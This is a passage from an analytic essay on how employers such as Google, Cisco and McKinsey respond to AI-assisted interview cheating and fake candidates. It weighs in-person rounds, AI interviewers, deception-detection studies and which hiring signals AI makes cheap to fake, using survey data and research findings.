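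Pichai did not say which jobs the change covered. In *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*, Shibu (2025) reported that Google required at least one in-person round for potential hires, while the Wall Street Journal had written "for some roles". Candidates' accounts fit the Journal's narrower version. One who interviewed in Mountain View in December 2025 wrote on the review site Glassdoor that Google paid for a flight and hotel for the in-person stage. Also on Glassdoor, a candidate in New York reported two in-person technical rounds in April 2026, but another in Mountain View that month described at least six rounds, all virtual. A candidate for an engineering manager's job had two remote rounds and then three in person, according to Exponent's *Google Engineering Manager (EM) Interview Guide*.

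Four anonymous accounts can't show how common each arrangement is, but they are consistent with an August interview guide from Georgia Southern University (2026). According to the guide, Google has moved some final rounds back to its offices, partly to reduce cheating, and a candidate may have some rounds there and others by video. Google is also piloting a coding round in which candidates may use its Gemini model, according to Exponent's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), so it is now testing both skills Pichai mentioned.

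Cisco was more worried about who its applicants were. *How Cisco is leaning on recruiting and upskilling staff* (Fore, 2025) links the company's added verification steps to fake candidates, often tied to North Korea. Scott McGuckin, Cisco's global head of talent acquisition, told Fore that these steps include enhanced background checks that "may involve an in-person component", which is a much weaker commitment than Pichai's. According to Cisco's careers page, *A process designed around you*, interviewers meet candidates over Webex (Cisco's video-call service), by phone or in person, and the process varies by team and role, so someone could still get a job there without meeting anyone in person.

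Cisco relies more on rules to deal with AI-written answers. Its careers page allows candidates to prepare with AI but forbids them to read from an AI-written script or generate a solution to a coding problem in real time. *GenAI Best Practices and Permitted Uses* (Holloway, 2026) describes similar guidelines on Cisco's Talent Bridge careers platform that apply to every candidate, role and stage. *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism* (Hatch, 2026) reports that one Cisco unit, ThousandEyes, saw so much AI-assisted cheating in 2025 that it replaced its coding rounds with take-home challenges rather than office visits.

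McKinsey was the first of the three to act. Shibu reports that since about early 2024 it has asked hiring managers to schedule at least one in-person meeting with a candidate before making an offer. According to Red Hot Cyber, the original purpose was to see how candidates connect with people, which matters because consultants work with clients, and AI fraud later strengthened the case for meeting in person.

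McKinsey also kept virtual interviews. Candidates in these must be alone, use one screen and have no prepared notes, and McKinsey may withdraw an offer from anyone who breaks the rules. In October 2026 it was testing a ten-minute conversation with an AI-simulated client on undergraduates at some North American offices, according to 이 (2026), *신입 면접에 AI 고객 도입…“10분간 대화하는 능력 보고 뽑는다* ("AI clients introduced in entry-level interviews").

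| Company | In-person step | Since | Main reason | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least one round, for some roles | 2025 | To test fundamentals without AI | Mix of remote and in-person rounds, August 2026 |
| Cisco | Possible part of a background check | By 2025 | Fake candidates | Interviews by video, phone or in person, 2026 |
| McKinsey | At least one meeting before an offer | About early 2024 | To see how candidates deal with people | Meeting still requested, August 2025 |

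Google, Cisco and McKinsey have each added an in-person step to a hiring process that remains largely remote. None has gone back to the old system, in which a candidate spent a day at the office and met everyone there.

### How far the shift has spread

Deloitte acted earlier, announcing in September 2024 that it was bringing back face-to-face interviews in the UK to stop graduate and apprentice applicants from using AI to cheat, Fortune reported. But examples from large firms can't show how common the practice is, and the available figures measure different things.

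| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in 2024, 30% in 2025 | Coda Search/Staffing | Share of its clients that request in-person interviews, by its own estimate |
| 74% in 2025 | Gartner | Organisations "turning to" in-person interviews to combat candidate fraud |
| 39% in 2025 | Greenhouse | US hiring managers adding in-person interviews to verify candidates |
| Over half in 2026 | Greenhouse | Employers in five countries that added an extra human interview |

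News stories quote the first figure most. It comes from Coda Search/Staffing, which Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* describes as a Dallas recruitment firm. heise online's *Cheating with AI* reports that the numbers are an estimate by the head of the firm, which recruits for IT jobs. They therefore cover one company in the part of the labour market where AI help is most useful. They also count what clients ask for, which may differ from what they do, because a client may drop the request when a good candidate lives far away.

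Gartner described its 74% as organisations "turning to" in-person interviews, which could include employers that had never stopped holding them. Another figure attributed to Gartner, 72.4% of recruiting leaders, is close enough that it may come from the same research. Greenhouse's 39% is more useful, because Greenhouse counted managers who had made a change and asked them why. The newer Greenhouse survey shows that employers want a person to talk to the candidate as AI takes over the early interviews. It gives little evidence of where they want this to happen, because Employment Practices Solutions describes the addition only as an extra human interview, which an employer could hold by video.

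These percentages are shares of employers, so an employer that holds one interview in person counts as much as one that holds them all. In late 2023, recruiters told Gartner that they held 68% of their interviews virtually, according to WorkLife (2024). If 74% of employers held only the last of five interviews in person and the rest held none, 85% of all interviews would still be remote, even if every candidate reached the last one. The remote share would be higher in practice because most candidates drop out earlier. The evidence is consistent with a wide return of in-person final rounds, especially in technical hiring, and no return at earlier stages.

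### What a meeting stops

An in-person technical interview makes several kinds of fraud much harder. The interviewer can see the candidate's hands, eyes and desk, so reading answers from a hidden window is nearly impossible. A worker in another country has to travel to the interview or pay someone else to go, and face-swapping software can't disguise whoever attends because it only alters video.

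A paid local stand-in can still attend an in-person step. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), facilitators in the United States already satisfy in-person steps in the I-9 check. Cisco's approach is vulnerable to this if the in-person part of its background check is only a look at someone's papers. Google's in-person coding round would be harder for a stand-in.

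Meeting in person also doesn't stop a candidate from rehearsing. In *Tech hiring* (Gergely, 2025), Herval Freire, head of engineering at the software company maestro.dev, complains that coding problems were partly a test of memory even before AI, because some people got good at memorising them. A candidate who has memorised the solutions to fifty standard puzzles can recite one at a whiteboard as easily as on a video call.

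The in-person round also comes too late to help some honest candidates. Suppose 100 people take a remote test and 20 of them secretly use AI. If 60% of those 20 pass, along with 20% of the other 80, then 12 of the 28 finalists cheated. Interviewers may spot all 12 in person, but the company has still paid for 12 wasted trips. If it had room for only 28 finalists, 12 honest candidates have lost places to people who could not do the work.

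### Evidence on results

None of the three companies seems to have published figures on whether its in-person step caught more frauds or led to better hires. The surveys don't show this either. SocialTalent's *Stop Blaming Zoom* points out that Greenhouse's 39% measures what managers do, not whether it prevents cheating. That is correct, though SocialTalent sells interviewer training as the alternative. Gartner's caution that video interviews "won't prevent" fraud also covered in-person interviews.

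The best evidence for in-person rounds is indirect and comes from cases in which remote interviews failed. Gergely describes a fully remote software company of about 1,000 people that dismissed a senior data engineer after two weeks. The manager suspected the engineer's CV was false and, on a video call, asked the engineer to keep both hands in view and answer a question about a tool the CV listed as a speciality. The engineer had no coherent answer and admitted to passing the interviews with ChatGPT's voice mode, an AI search engine and Interview Coder. Over the next two weeks, the company flagged 5 of 50 applicants as almost certainly using AI. An in-person round would probably have prevented this hire, but asking the same question in a remote interview, with the candidate's hands in view, might have done so too.

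Google could measure the effect better than most employers because some of its candidates take remote and in-person rounds for the same job. If the two sets of scores used to agree and now diverge for a minority of candidates, the size of that minority would be a fair estimate of how many had help. The estimate would need correcting for nerves, since some people do worse with an interviewer beside them, and for the fact that only candidates who did well remotely are invited to interview in person.

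### Honest answers and good predictions

Even if an employer were certain that every answer was the candidate's own, it would still need to know whether the answers predict job performance. Psychologists call this predictive validity and usually measure it as the correlation between interview scores and later performance ratings. A correlation of 0 means that the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

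A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* reanalysed decades of such studies. The average correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. That was the highest of any method the review compared. For unstructured interviews, which are closer to a conversation, the average was 0.19. A widely cited 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter had reported 0.51 and 0.38. Researchers can follow only the people an employer hired, so they adjust their results upwards, and Sackett's team argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much.

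If an employer interviews ten people and hires the one with the highest score, that person's score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation between interview scores and job performance gives the hire's expected performance, which is about 0.65 standard deviations above the average candidate's with a structured interview and 0.29 with an unstructured one.

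Suppose the structured interview is held by video and 30% of the people it selects were reading AI answers. If the cheaters are as good as the average candidate, the expected gain falls to 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.45, which is still more than the gain from an unstructured in-person interview with no cheating. If they are a full standard deviation worse than the average candidate, the gain falls to about 0.15, which is less than the gain from the unstructured interview. An employer that expects few cheaters, or fairly competent ones, may therefore gain more from better questions than from flying candidates in, but one that expects impostors with no relevant skill should want to meet candidates in person.

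An employer can do both, and a structured interview in the office should be better than either. But the reviews separate interviews by how structured they are, and their figures give no reason to think that meeting in an office adds validity apart from keeping cheats out. Alan Henshaw, a recruiter quoted by SHRM, an association for HR professionals, says managers get more information about a candidate in person but also have more room for unconscious bias, because what they have in common with the candidate is more evident. Recruiters who feel that they read people better face to face may be right about rapport, but the low figure for unstructured interviews is a reason to be wary of this opinion.

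Google's in-person round may not predict job performance well, because the job is changing. Pichai said in the podcast that around 30% of Google's code used AI suggestions. By April 2026 he put the AI-generated share of new code at 75%, according to Exponent. A test of unaided coding predicts performance there only if people who understand the fundamentals are better at directing and checking the AI. That seems likely, since engineers have to notice when the model is wrong, but the older studies could not have tested it.

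### Other reasons to meet in person

Companies and recruiters cite cheating as the reason for in-person rounds, an explanation that makes them look vigilant. Several other things changed in the same years, so other explanations are worth checking.

A weak job market probably made in-person rounds easier to impose. When jobs are scarce, candidates put up with a day's travel that they would have refused in 2021, and Shibu notes that the news came as US figures put employment growth at a near-decade low. Yet employers were not getting everyone they wanted. Only 48% of candidates accepted their job offers in the last quarter of 2025, down from 85% two years earlier, according to Gartner (2026), which attributes the drop to people valuing stability over a possible step up. Engineering managers also told Gergely that hiring had become harder even though more engineers were competing for fewer jobs.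 The weak market does not explain why demand for in-person rounds is strongest for software jobs, where AI can solve the usual test, though software hiring had also slowed more than most.

Companies may also have resumed in-person interviews because their staff had returned to the office. This partly fits Google, whose co-founder Sergey Brin urged employees working on AI to be in the office at least every weekday, Fortune (2025) reported. A company that wants its staff in the office has an obvious reason to interview candidates there. But many firms had recalled their staff before they changed their interviews. Maryland Smith's *Work May Be Returning to In-Person, But the Job Interview Isn't*, from the University of Maryland's business school, described workers returning while most first interviews stayed virtual. Office policy also cannot be the reason at Cisco, which tells applicants that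 people in remote roles need not come to an office, or at the company that dismissed the data engineer, which was considering in-person final interviews despite being fully remote.

Candidates may also prefer to interview in person. In a 2023 American Staffing Association poll of 2,019 US adults, 70% preferred in-person interviews, 17% video and 9% the telephone, SHRM reports. In 2025, 62% of candidates told Gartner that they were more likely to apply for a job if the employer required in-person interviews. These answers suggest that the requirement does not drive most applicants away. But the preference cannot explain the shift toward in-person rounds in 2024 and 2025, because it has hardly changed since before the pandemic, when most candidates also preferred meeting in person, according to SHRM. Respondents were probably also picturing a local office rather than one they would have to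 fly to.

Many hiring managers also wanted to return to in-person interviews. Rachelle Roberts, a recruiter at the consulting firm Slalom, told SHRM that managers were "very excited" to switch back, before most of the publicity about AI cheating. Some of them may have got a budget because of fraud for something they already liked. The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely's newsletter, adds that a big company may find it easier to bring back in-person interviews than to introduce anti-cheating policies. Such a company would still be responding to cheating, but would have chosen its response partly for convenience.

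AI-written answers look like the main reason for in-person rounds at Google and in technical hiring generally, while identity fraud looks like the main reason at Cisco. McKinsey's in-person rule had another purpose from the start, so McKinsey does not belong among the employers that returned to in-person interviews because of AI.

### What it costs, and who pays

The fully remote company in Gergely's account expected to spend $1,500 to $2,000 on travel and accommodation for each in-person interview. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how many people it invites. Suppose a bad hire costs $50,000 in wages, lost time and a second search. Flying in four finalists at $1,750 each costs $7,000, which pays off only if it prevents a bad hire in at least one of every seven searches. Flying in only the intended hire costs $1,750 and pays off if it prevents a bad hire in about one of every 29.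 A single meeting before the offer, like McKinsey's, is therefore cheaper, but if it goes badly, the employer has to return to a runner-up who may have taken another job.

In-person rounds also slow hiring. Roberts says that decisions come sooner when nobody has to travel, and Watrous, a Gartner analyst, warns that employers already lose qualified candidates to delays in scheduling interviews. She also notes that organisations hiring remote staff keep their interviews virtual to handle high volumes and limit travel. Impostors apply most often for these remote jobs, so in-person rounds add the most time and travel to the hiring that most needs them.

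In-person rounds also shrink the pool of candidates. The senior director at the remote company expected that it might start to prefer local people, who cost less to invite, and that some others would be unable or unwilling to travel. A company that went remote to hire from anywhere would lose some of that benefit. Having to travel helps keep out impostors abroad, but how hard the trip is for honest candidates depends on distance, money and family, which have little to do with ability.

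Paying for the flight, as Google did for at least one candidate, covers the travel expense but not the other burdens of an in-person interview. A parent still needs someone to look after the children, a person caring for a sick relative may not be able to leave overnight, and an employee with little holiday has to use some of it. A day of travel can also exhaust someone with a chronic illness or limited mobility, so their interview performance reflects their exhaustion as well as their ability. Nobody seems to have counted how many such people withdraw when an employer adds an in-person round.

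US disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, which may mean a remote interview, but it does not give carers a similar right. An employer that allows an exception to in-person interviews can still guard against fraud, for instance by sending a colleague to the candidate or booking a supervised room near their home. It should decide on the alternative in advance, because candidates who have just read about fake applicants may reasonably fear that asking for an exception will make them look like one.

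### When selective checks become discrimination

An employer might save money by holding in-person rounds only for candidates who seem suspicious, but this is legally the riskiest approach. Welling and colleagues warn that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions based on national origin or race, and that immigration law separately forbids discrimination by citizenship status and unfair demands for documents. A recruiter who invites only applicants with a foreign accent or a Korean surname to the office could violate Title VII, even if the recruiter is sincerely worried about North Korea.

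They advise employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar roles, to choose those roles based on security and access risks, and to record objective reasons for any further step. A login from an unexpected place or a request to send the laptop elsewhere would count as an objective reason. Under this approach, a company could require a meeting with every finalist for jobs that give access to customer data and with none for other jobs, but it would be harder to require one only from finalists who made the interviewer uneasy.

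The same caution applies when an employer checks a new hire's documents in person. Demanding more than the I-9 rules require, such as an extra passport or birth certificate, can be unlawful even as a precaution. Welling and colleagues recommend accepting documents that look valid and referring any suspected fraud to trained staff and lawyers.

Exempting some candidates from the in-person round can also cause problems. The remote company in Gergely's account was considering an exemption for candidates referred by someone it trusted, as four of its five most recent hires had been. A referral from someone who has worked with the candidate is good evidence of identity and some evidence of ability. But people tend to recommend others like themselves, so if most of the staff share a background, candidates from other backgrounds will have to travel more often.

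## Employers that changed the test instead

An employer that doesn't want to fly its finalists in can change the test. It can allow AI in the interview, have AI conduct it, or rely on evidence that takes a candidate longer to produce.

### Interviews that allow AI

An employer that allows AI in interviews does not have to catch candidates using it. Google and Meta are trying out interviews of this kind, and Pandium already allows AI in its in-person coding test, where candidates have to explain their work. Neither Google nor Meta seems to have published how candidates do in these interviews, or whether those who pass are better engineers.

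The finished code is weak evidence of skill in such a test because the model may have written all of it. Candidates still differ in whether they notice the model's mistakes, but this only shows if the model makes some. Suppose it solves a problem correctly 80% of the time, and a strong candidate fixes three-quarters of its mistakes while a weak one fixes none. The strong candidate then submits a correct solution 95% of the time and the weak one 80%, so one problem does little to distinguish them. If the model is right only half the time, the figures are 87.5% and 50%. The employer therefore needs problems that current models often get wrong, and has to replace them as models improve. It can also grade the candidate's explanation, as Pandium does, but this takes an engineer's time for every candidate.

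Mahmoud and colleagues asked their 24 hiring professionals and 56 university teachers of computing to rate twelve skills for new software engineers. Both groups rated critical evaluation of AI-generated output among the most important. The hiring professionals had a lower opinion of graduates' readiness than the teachers did, mainly in basic skills that don't involve AI. This is a reason to keep a round without AI alongside one that allows it, as Google is doing, but 24 people recruited largely through the researchers' contacts aren't a representative sample of the industry.

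### Interviews conducted by AI

The best evidence on AI interviewers comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service workers in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Of the 70,884 applications that arrived between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 20% to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 20% choose between the two.

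A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes, usually by telephone. The agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI and followed the same question guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer, whether the AI or a recruiter had asked the questions.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative gain with AI |
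|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% | none |

The first three rows are shares of all applicants in the group, and the last is calculated from the published counts. AI interviews led to about ten more people starting work per 1,000 applicants. People hired after AI interviews were no more likely to stay than other hires, so the gain came from more offers and more people turning up after accepting one. The revised version, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that hired workers' productivity did not decline.

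The AI agent covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews. Recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs, partly because they ended interviews early more often. Recruiters gave slightly higher scores to the AI's interviews than to their own but relied on those scores less. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9 to 10 percentage points when a recruiter had held the interview, but by only 4 to 7 points when the AI had. Recruiters also gave more weight to the English test after AI interviews.

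With AI interviews, the median remote hire took 22 days instead of 19. Applicants got an interview sooner, but recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted.

PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that the result comes from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

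### Whether AI interviewers resist AI-assisted candidates

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment varied who asked the questions but did not measure whether candidates had help with their answers, so it does not show that AI interviewers resist candidates who use AI. If equal shares of both groups had read from an interview assistant, the results could look much the same. The researchers mention that applicants may try to game an AI interviewer by reading from a script or repeating buzzwords, but they did not test how well their AI interviewer handled these tactics.

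The applicants also had less reason to cheat than a software engineer would. An interview assistant at $20 to $50 a month would cost them 5% to 18% of a month's pay, and many of the questions were about shifts, commuting and past jobs, which applicants could answer better than a model. Someone who had read out an assistant's answers could still last a month in a call centre.

One mildly worrying result is that, among applicants given a choice, those who picked the AI scored lower on the tests than those who picked a person. They averaged 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in reasoning. Weaker applicants may expect an AI to be easier to impress, or they may just have liked being able to talk straight away.

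*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly. It reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that two of the authors are affiliated with. The platform's AI holds 30- to 40-minute interviews that include a short coding task for technical jobs. In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw the AI's report along with the CVs, and others saw only the CVs and a score based on them. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had picked whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those picked with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The second experiment, in a live hiring process, found a similar gap of 20 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero.

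If the AI interview had mainly rewarded hidden help, the candidates picked with its report should have done worse in the hiring manager's interview. They did not, which is somewhat reassuring, but an assistant that works in a first interview can also work in a second one held online.

The AI interview was good at exposing padded CVs. About 21% of those who completed it in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no ability. An independent expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on whether a candidate had shown any ability in a skill. The AI therefore judges answers much as an expert would, but a candidate reading good answers from a hidden screen could presumably fool them both. No one seems to have published an experiment testing this on an AI interviewer.

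### Whether software notices exaggeration

Candidates exaggerated long before they could read out AI answers. Two papers seem to contradict each other on whether software notices. Melancon (2026) reports in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* that researchers led from the University of Georgia found that AI did not penalise candidates who stretched the truth, while human evaluators generally did. The other paper reported that software recognises such behaviour much better than human interviewers do. Hung-Yue Suen and Che-Wei Liu co-wrote both papers.

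The AI in the Georgia study scored recordings rather than conducting interviews. The appendix to *From Opacity to Transparency* (Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 466 people recorded answers to two questions for a management job. The researchers told some of them that a person would evaluate the video, some that AI would, and some that AI would and what it would look for. Participants then rated how much they had invented on a scale from 1 to 7. Those told only that AI would judge them scored about 0.45 points higher than those who expected a person, and explaining the criteria removed the difference. Few admitted much invention. When the experiment was repeated with higher pay, the average was below 2 even among those told only that AI would judge them.

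The software used facial expressions to produce an "affinity" score for traits such as politeness and trustworthiness. The group that exaggerated most averaged 61 out of 100 and the other two groups averaged 57, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A program that rates agreeableness from facial expressions can't detect whether the project a candidate describes ever happened, so we can't infer from its failure how well software that analyses the candidate's words would work.

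Suen, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, trained software to detect faking. They used recorded interviews with 121 real applicants to a Taiwanese company, who reported confidentially afterwards how much they had promoted themselves honestly and how much they had invented or hidden things. The software learned to predict these reports from face and head movements. On 30 new videos, its predictions correlated with the applicants' reports at 0.53 to 0.72. Estimates by experienced HR professionals correlated with the reports at −0.26 to 0.15, so they were about as good as guesses.

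The paper's main claim is that the software explained 91% of the variation in honest self-presentation and 84% in deceptive self-presentation. These figures come from the original 121 applicants, whose videos the researchers cut into overlapping clips. If clips of the same person appeared in both the training data and the test data, the software could have done well just by recognising the person. On the 30 new videos, the correlations correspond to 28% to 52% of the variation, and even these figures are rough because the sample is so small.

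| | Georgia study | Taiwan study |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Rated how agreeable a candidate seemed | Predicted how much faking a candidate would admit |
| What the human judges did | Rated the candidate's performance | Estimated the candidate's honesty and faking |
| What the researchers compared | Groups that had received different instructions | Individual applicants |

The results for human judges are also compatible, because an evaluator can mark down an answer that sounds inflated without being able to tell which of three candidates invented a story. Both studies rely on people's own accounts of their honesty, and someone who lied in the interview may also lie in the questionnaire.

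However, *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025) found that AI and human raters both struggled to detect deception accurately. None of these studies tested AI-written answers. Software that analyzes faces might detect a candidate reading from a screen, but it might also flag an honest candidate who is nervous and holds still.

### Candidates who drop out

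Employers that automate interviews also lose applicants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for three American technology jobs to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. The recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points (about 53%), and the live one cut it by 17 points (20%), which implies that about 85% continued when there was no interview.

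Highly qualified applicants dropped out too, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more competitors in them. People were to evaluate about half of the recorded interviews, so these findings concern recording as much as AI. The figure for live interviews is rough because that group had only 94 applicants.

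In Aka and colleagues' experiments, 75% of the applicants invited to an AI interview did not complete it. Some would have dropped out without an interview, as about 15% did in Avery and colleagues' study. CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of those who had not completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed it and failed. Aka and colleagues conclude that the interview sorts people by how motivated they are to find work.

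An AI interview can therefore show that an applicant is willing to make an effort, as a tailored letter used to do on Freelancer.com. The 1,108 people who completed the interview in the first experiment spent roughly 650 hours on it in total, and no recruiter had to conduct one. The requirement could also deter people who apply in bulk. The North Korean team whose records Nisos obtained needed about 2,200 applications for each offer, and a 35-minute interview for each application would take nearly 1,300 hours, unless software could answer for them. But honest applicants would also have to spend the same time on every job they apply for.

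The Philippine applicants were much more willing to be interviewed by AI. Only 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to speak to an AI, and 78% of applicants given a choice picked it. They could talk to it almost immediately, and their interviews were shorter than those of micro1's candidates. The AI agent also called those who did not respond to the offer and explained how it worked before asking them to choose, which may have persuaded some of them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises follow-up research in which giving applicants the choice helped employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones.

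### Evidence that takes longer to produce

Interviews sample an hour or two of a candidate's behaviour, but employers can also ask for evidence built up over days or years. The 2022 review of hiring methods by Sackett's team found correlations with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review put job tryouts at 0.44 and reference checks at 0.26, though Sackett's team thought such older figures were generally too high. The correlation for years of experience was 0.18 in the 1998 review and below 0.1 in the 2022 review. Nearly all the underlying studies date from before ChatGPT, when employers could more safely assume that candidates had done their own work.

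Supervised tests are meant to restore that assumption. Supervision by webcam leads to the same disputes over false positives as interview monitoring. At a test centre, staff can check a candidate's identity card, face and desk without taking up an engineer's time. Most candidates live closer to a test centre than to the employer's office, but testing there still disadvantages people who live far from a centre, can't leave a dependant or need equipment the centre doesn't have.

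A paid trial shows how someone works with colleagues and handles unclear instructions, and a stand-in would have to do the job throughout the trial. For a job at $125,000 a year, one week costs about $2,400 in wages, plus the supervisor's time. But a trial does not check identity, and a capable North Korean programmer would probably pass it and have access to the company's systems in the meantime. An employer should therefore check identity first and limit what a trial worker can reach, as KnowBe4 does with new staff. Freelancers can take a trial easily, but people with full-time jobs may have to use holiday or resign, and a visa tied to one employer may forbid trial work.

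Work history is hard to build quickly, but a candidate who steals an identity gets the real person's career with it. Work history also reveals little about people early in their careers. Using past data from micro1, Aka and colleagues measured how well conventional information, such as CVs, predicted who would pass a final interview. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen candidate who passed ranks above one who failed, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.62 for junior candidates and 0.78 for the rest. Adding the AI interview report raised it to 0.79 and 0.86. An employer that reacts to fraud by trusting only long work histories therefore judges juniors by information that predicts little about them, and turns away some whom a good interview or test could have identified.

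A referral from a former colleague can confirm a candidate's identity as well as their ability, but only if the colleague sees who turns up. Losowsky's contact did not do so until after the interview. Referrals also depend on knowing someone. Avery and colleagues note that for much of history people got work through kinship, personal recommendations and local reputation. An employer that fills its remote jobs mainly through referrals partly returns to that system, and a capable programmer with no contacts at the company may never get an interview.

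## Which signals AI counterfeits cheaply: the cases compared

The cases in the earlier sections mostly divide between evidence that candidates can generate themselves, such as the good cover letter anyone can now produce, and evidence that needs another person's help, such as a referral.

### Ten signals side by side

The table compares what it took to fake each signal before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with what it takes now. The last column lists what software cannot supply.

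| Signal | Question it helps answer | Faking it before | Faking it now | What a person still has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | Ability, through effort | Time spent on each job post | One click | Nothing |
| Résumé claims | Ability | An invented career, written by hand | A new career for every advertisement | A referee, if the employer calls one |
| Remote test | Ability | A skilled friend or paid expert | A model, for standard problems | Nothing, unless someone supervises the test |
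| Spoken answers on video | Ability | A stand-in | An interview assistant at $20–50 a month | A speaker who can read naturally |
| Live face and voice | Identity, continuity | A stand-in, or a forged card with the impostor's photo | The same, or free software and about an hour's practice | Someone behind the altered face |
| Identity documents | Identity | A stolen or rented identity and a forger | The same, with easier picture editing | A real person's name and number |
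| Home address and device | Location, and identity weakly | A facilitator with a spare room | The same | Someone to receive the laptop and keep it running |
| Physical presence | Identity and continuity, plus ability if there is a test | A stand-in who travels | The same | A body in the room |
| Platform reviews | Ability | A rented account | The same | The account's owner, or paying customers |
| Verified work history | Ability | Someone else's identity | The same | The person who did the work |

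AI has made signals much easier to fake when the candidate produces text, speech or images and the employer judges them at a distance. The other signals depend on something the candidate does not control, such as a government register, a house or a customer who has paid. For example, a candidate can use a language model to invent six years at a car maker, but not to add themselves to its payroll records.

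A cheat who needs one of these things has to steal or rent it. Facilitators in the prosecuted North Korean cases took between 1% and 14% of the wages, far more than the price of an interview assistant. They also left parcels, bank transfers and messages that investigators could find, whereas a candidate who pastes a question into a chatbot leaves at most a record with the AI company.

### Cases that fit badly

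Employers judge a scanned driving licence remotely, as an image, but AI has reduced the work of faking one much less than the work of faking a letter. The New Jersey group was already putting workers' photographs on forged licences, but it had to steal names, birth dates and numbers that matched official records.

Platform reviews are also text and numbers on a screen, but they are harder to fake than letters because the site accepts them only after a job. A worker can earn good reviews by using AI to do the jobs, but the next customer can still judge from those reviews what the worker can deliver. The bigger weakness is that workers can rent accounts, as Oleksandr Didenko's customers did.

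Software can't fake physical presence, but a candidate can pay someone else to show up, as when Americans took drug tests for North Korean workers. This is expensive mainly when the stand-in also has to demonstrate skill in person.

Some fakes were affordable long before ChatGPT, as James Serra's 2013 story of the seven programmers shows. An interview assistant is cheaper than a stand-in, but the more important change may be that a candidate no longer has to find and trust an accomplice. That matters most to ordinary applicants, because organised groups already had accomplices.

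Cheaper production doesn't always make a signal less informative, either, as Cowgill and colleagues found for writers from non-English-speaking countries.

### Hiring on the record alone

If letters and tests are less informative, an employer could ignore them and hire on credentials and work history. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, work out when that is the right choice.

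In Qian and Yu's model, an employer fills a fixed share of places. It sees each applicant's record, summed up as one score, but not their other job-relevant qualities. To learn about those, it can ask for a report, such as a letter or a take-home assignment. Applicants can report their true quality without effort or exaggerate it with effort, and exaggerating takes less effort for people who are better at polishing. The employer announces its hiring rule in advance and keeps to it. Polishing skill has no value on the job, and among people with equal records it is unrelated to job skill. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at improving a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at operating.

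In their numerical example, an applicant is worth Z + 4X to the employer, where Z is the record and X the hidden quality, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employer hires half the applicants. Getting the job is worth 1 to an applicant, and claiming a quality r that is higher than X costs

(r − X)² / (2θ²),

where θ is polishing skill, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Nobody will spend more than the job is worth, so an applicant exaggerates by at most about 1.41 × θ. If the employer demands a report of 1.5, the best polisher can reach it with a true quality of 0.1, while the worst polisher falls short even with a true quality of 0.7.

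As polishing skill becomes more unequal, such cases outweigh the real differences in quality. Qian and Yu prove that the benefit of using reports then shrinks towards zero under any rule the employer could use, including rules that give different reports different odds of a job. The best rule approaches ranking by record alone, a result they call "strategic feature collapse".

The result depends on inequality in polishing skill. If everyone's θ rose by 0.5, the employer could raise its bar by 0.71 and the same people would pass. AI widened the spread of proposal scores in Galdin and Silbert's data, partly because many applicants did not use it, but Cui and colleagues found that it helped the least careful writers most.

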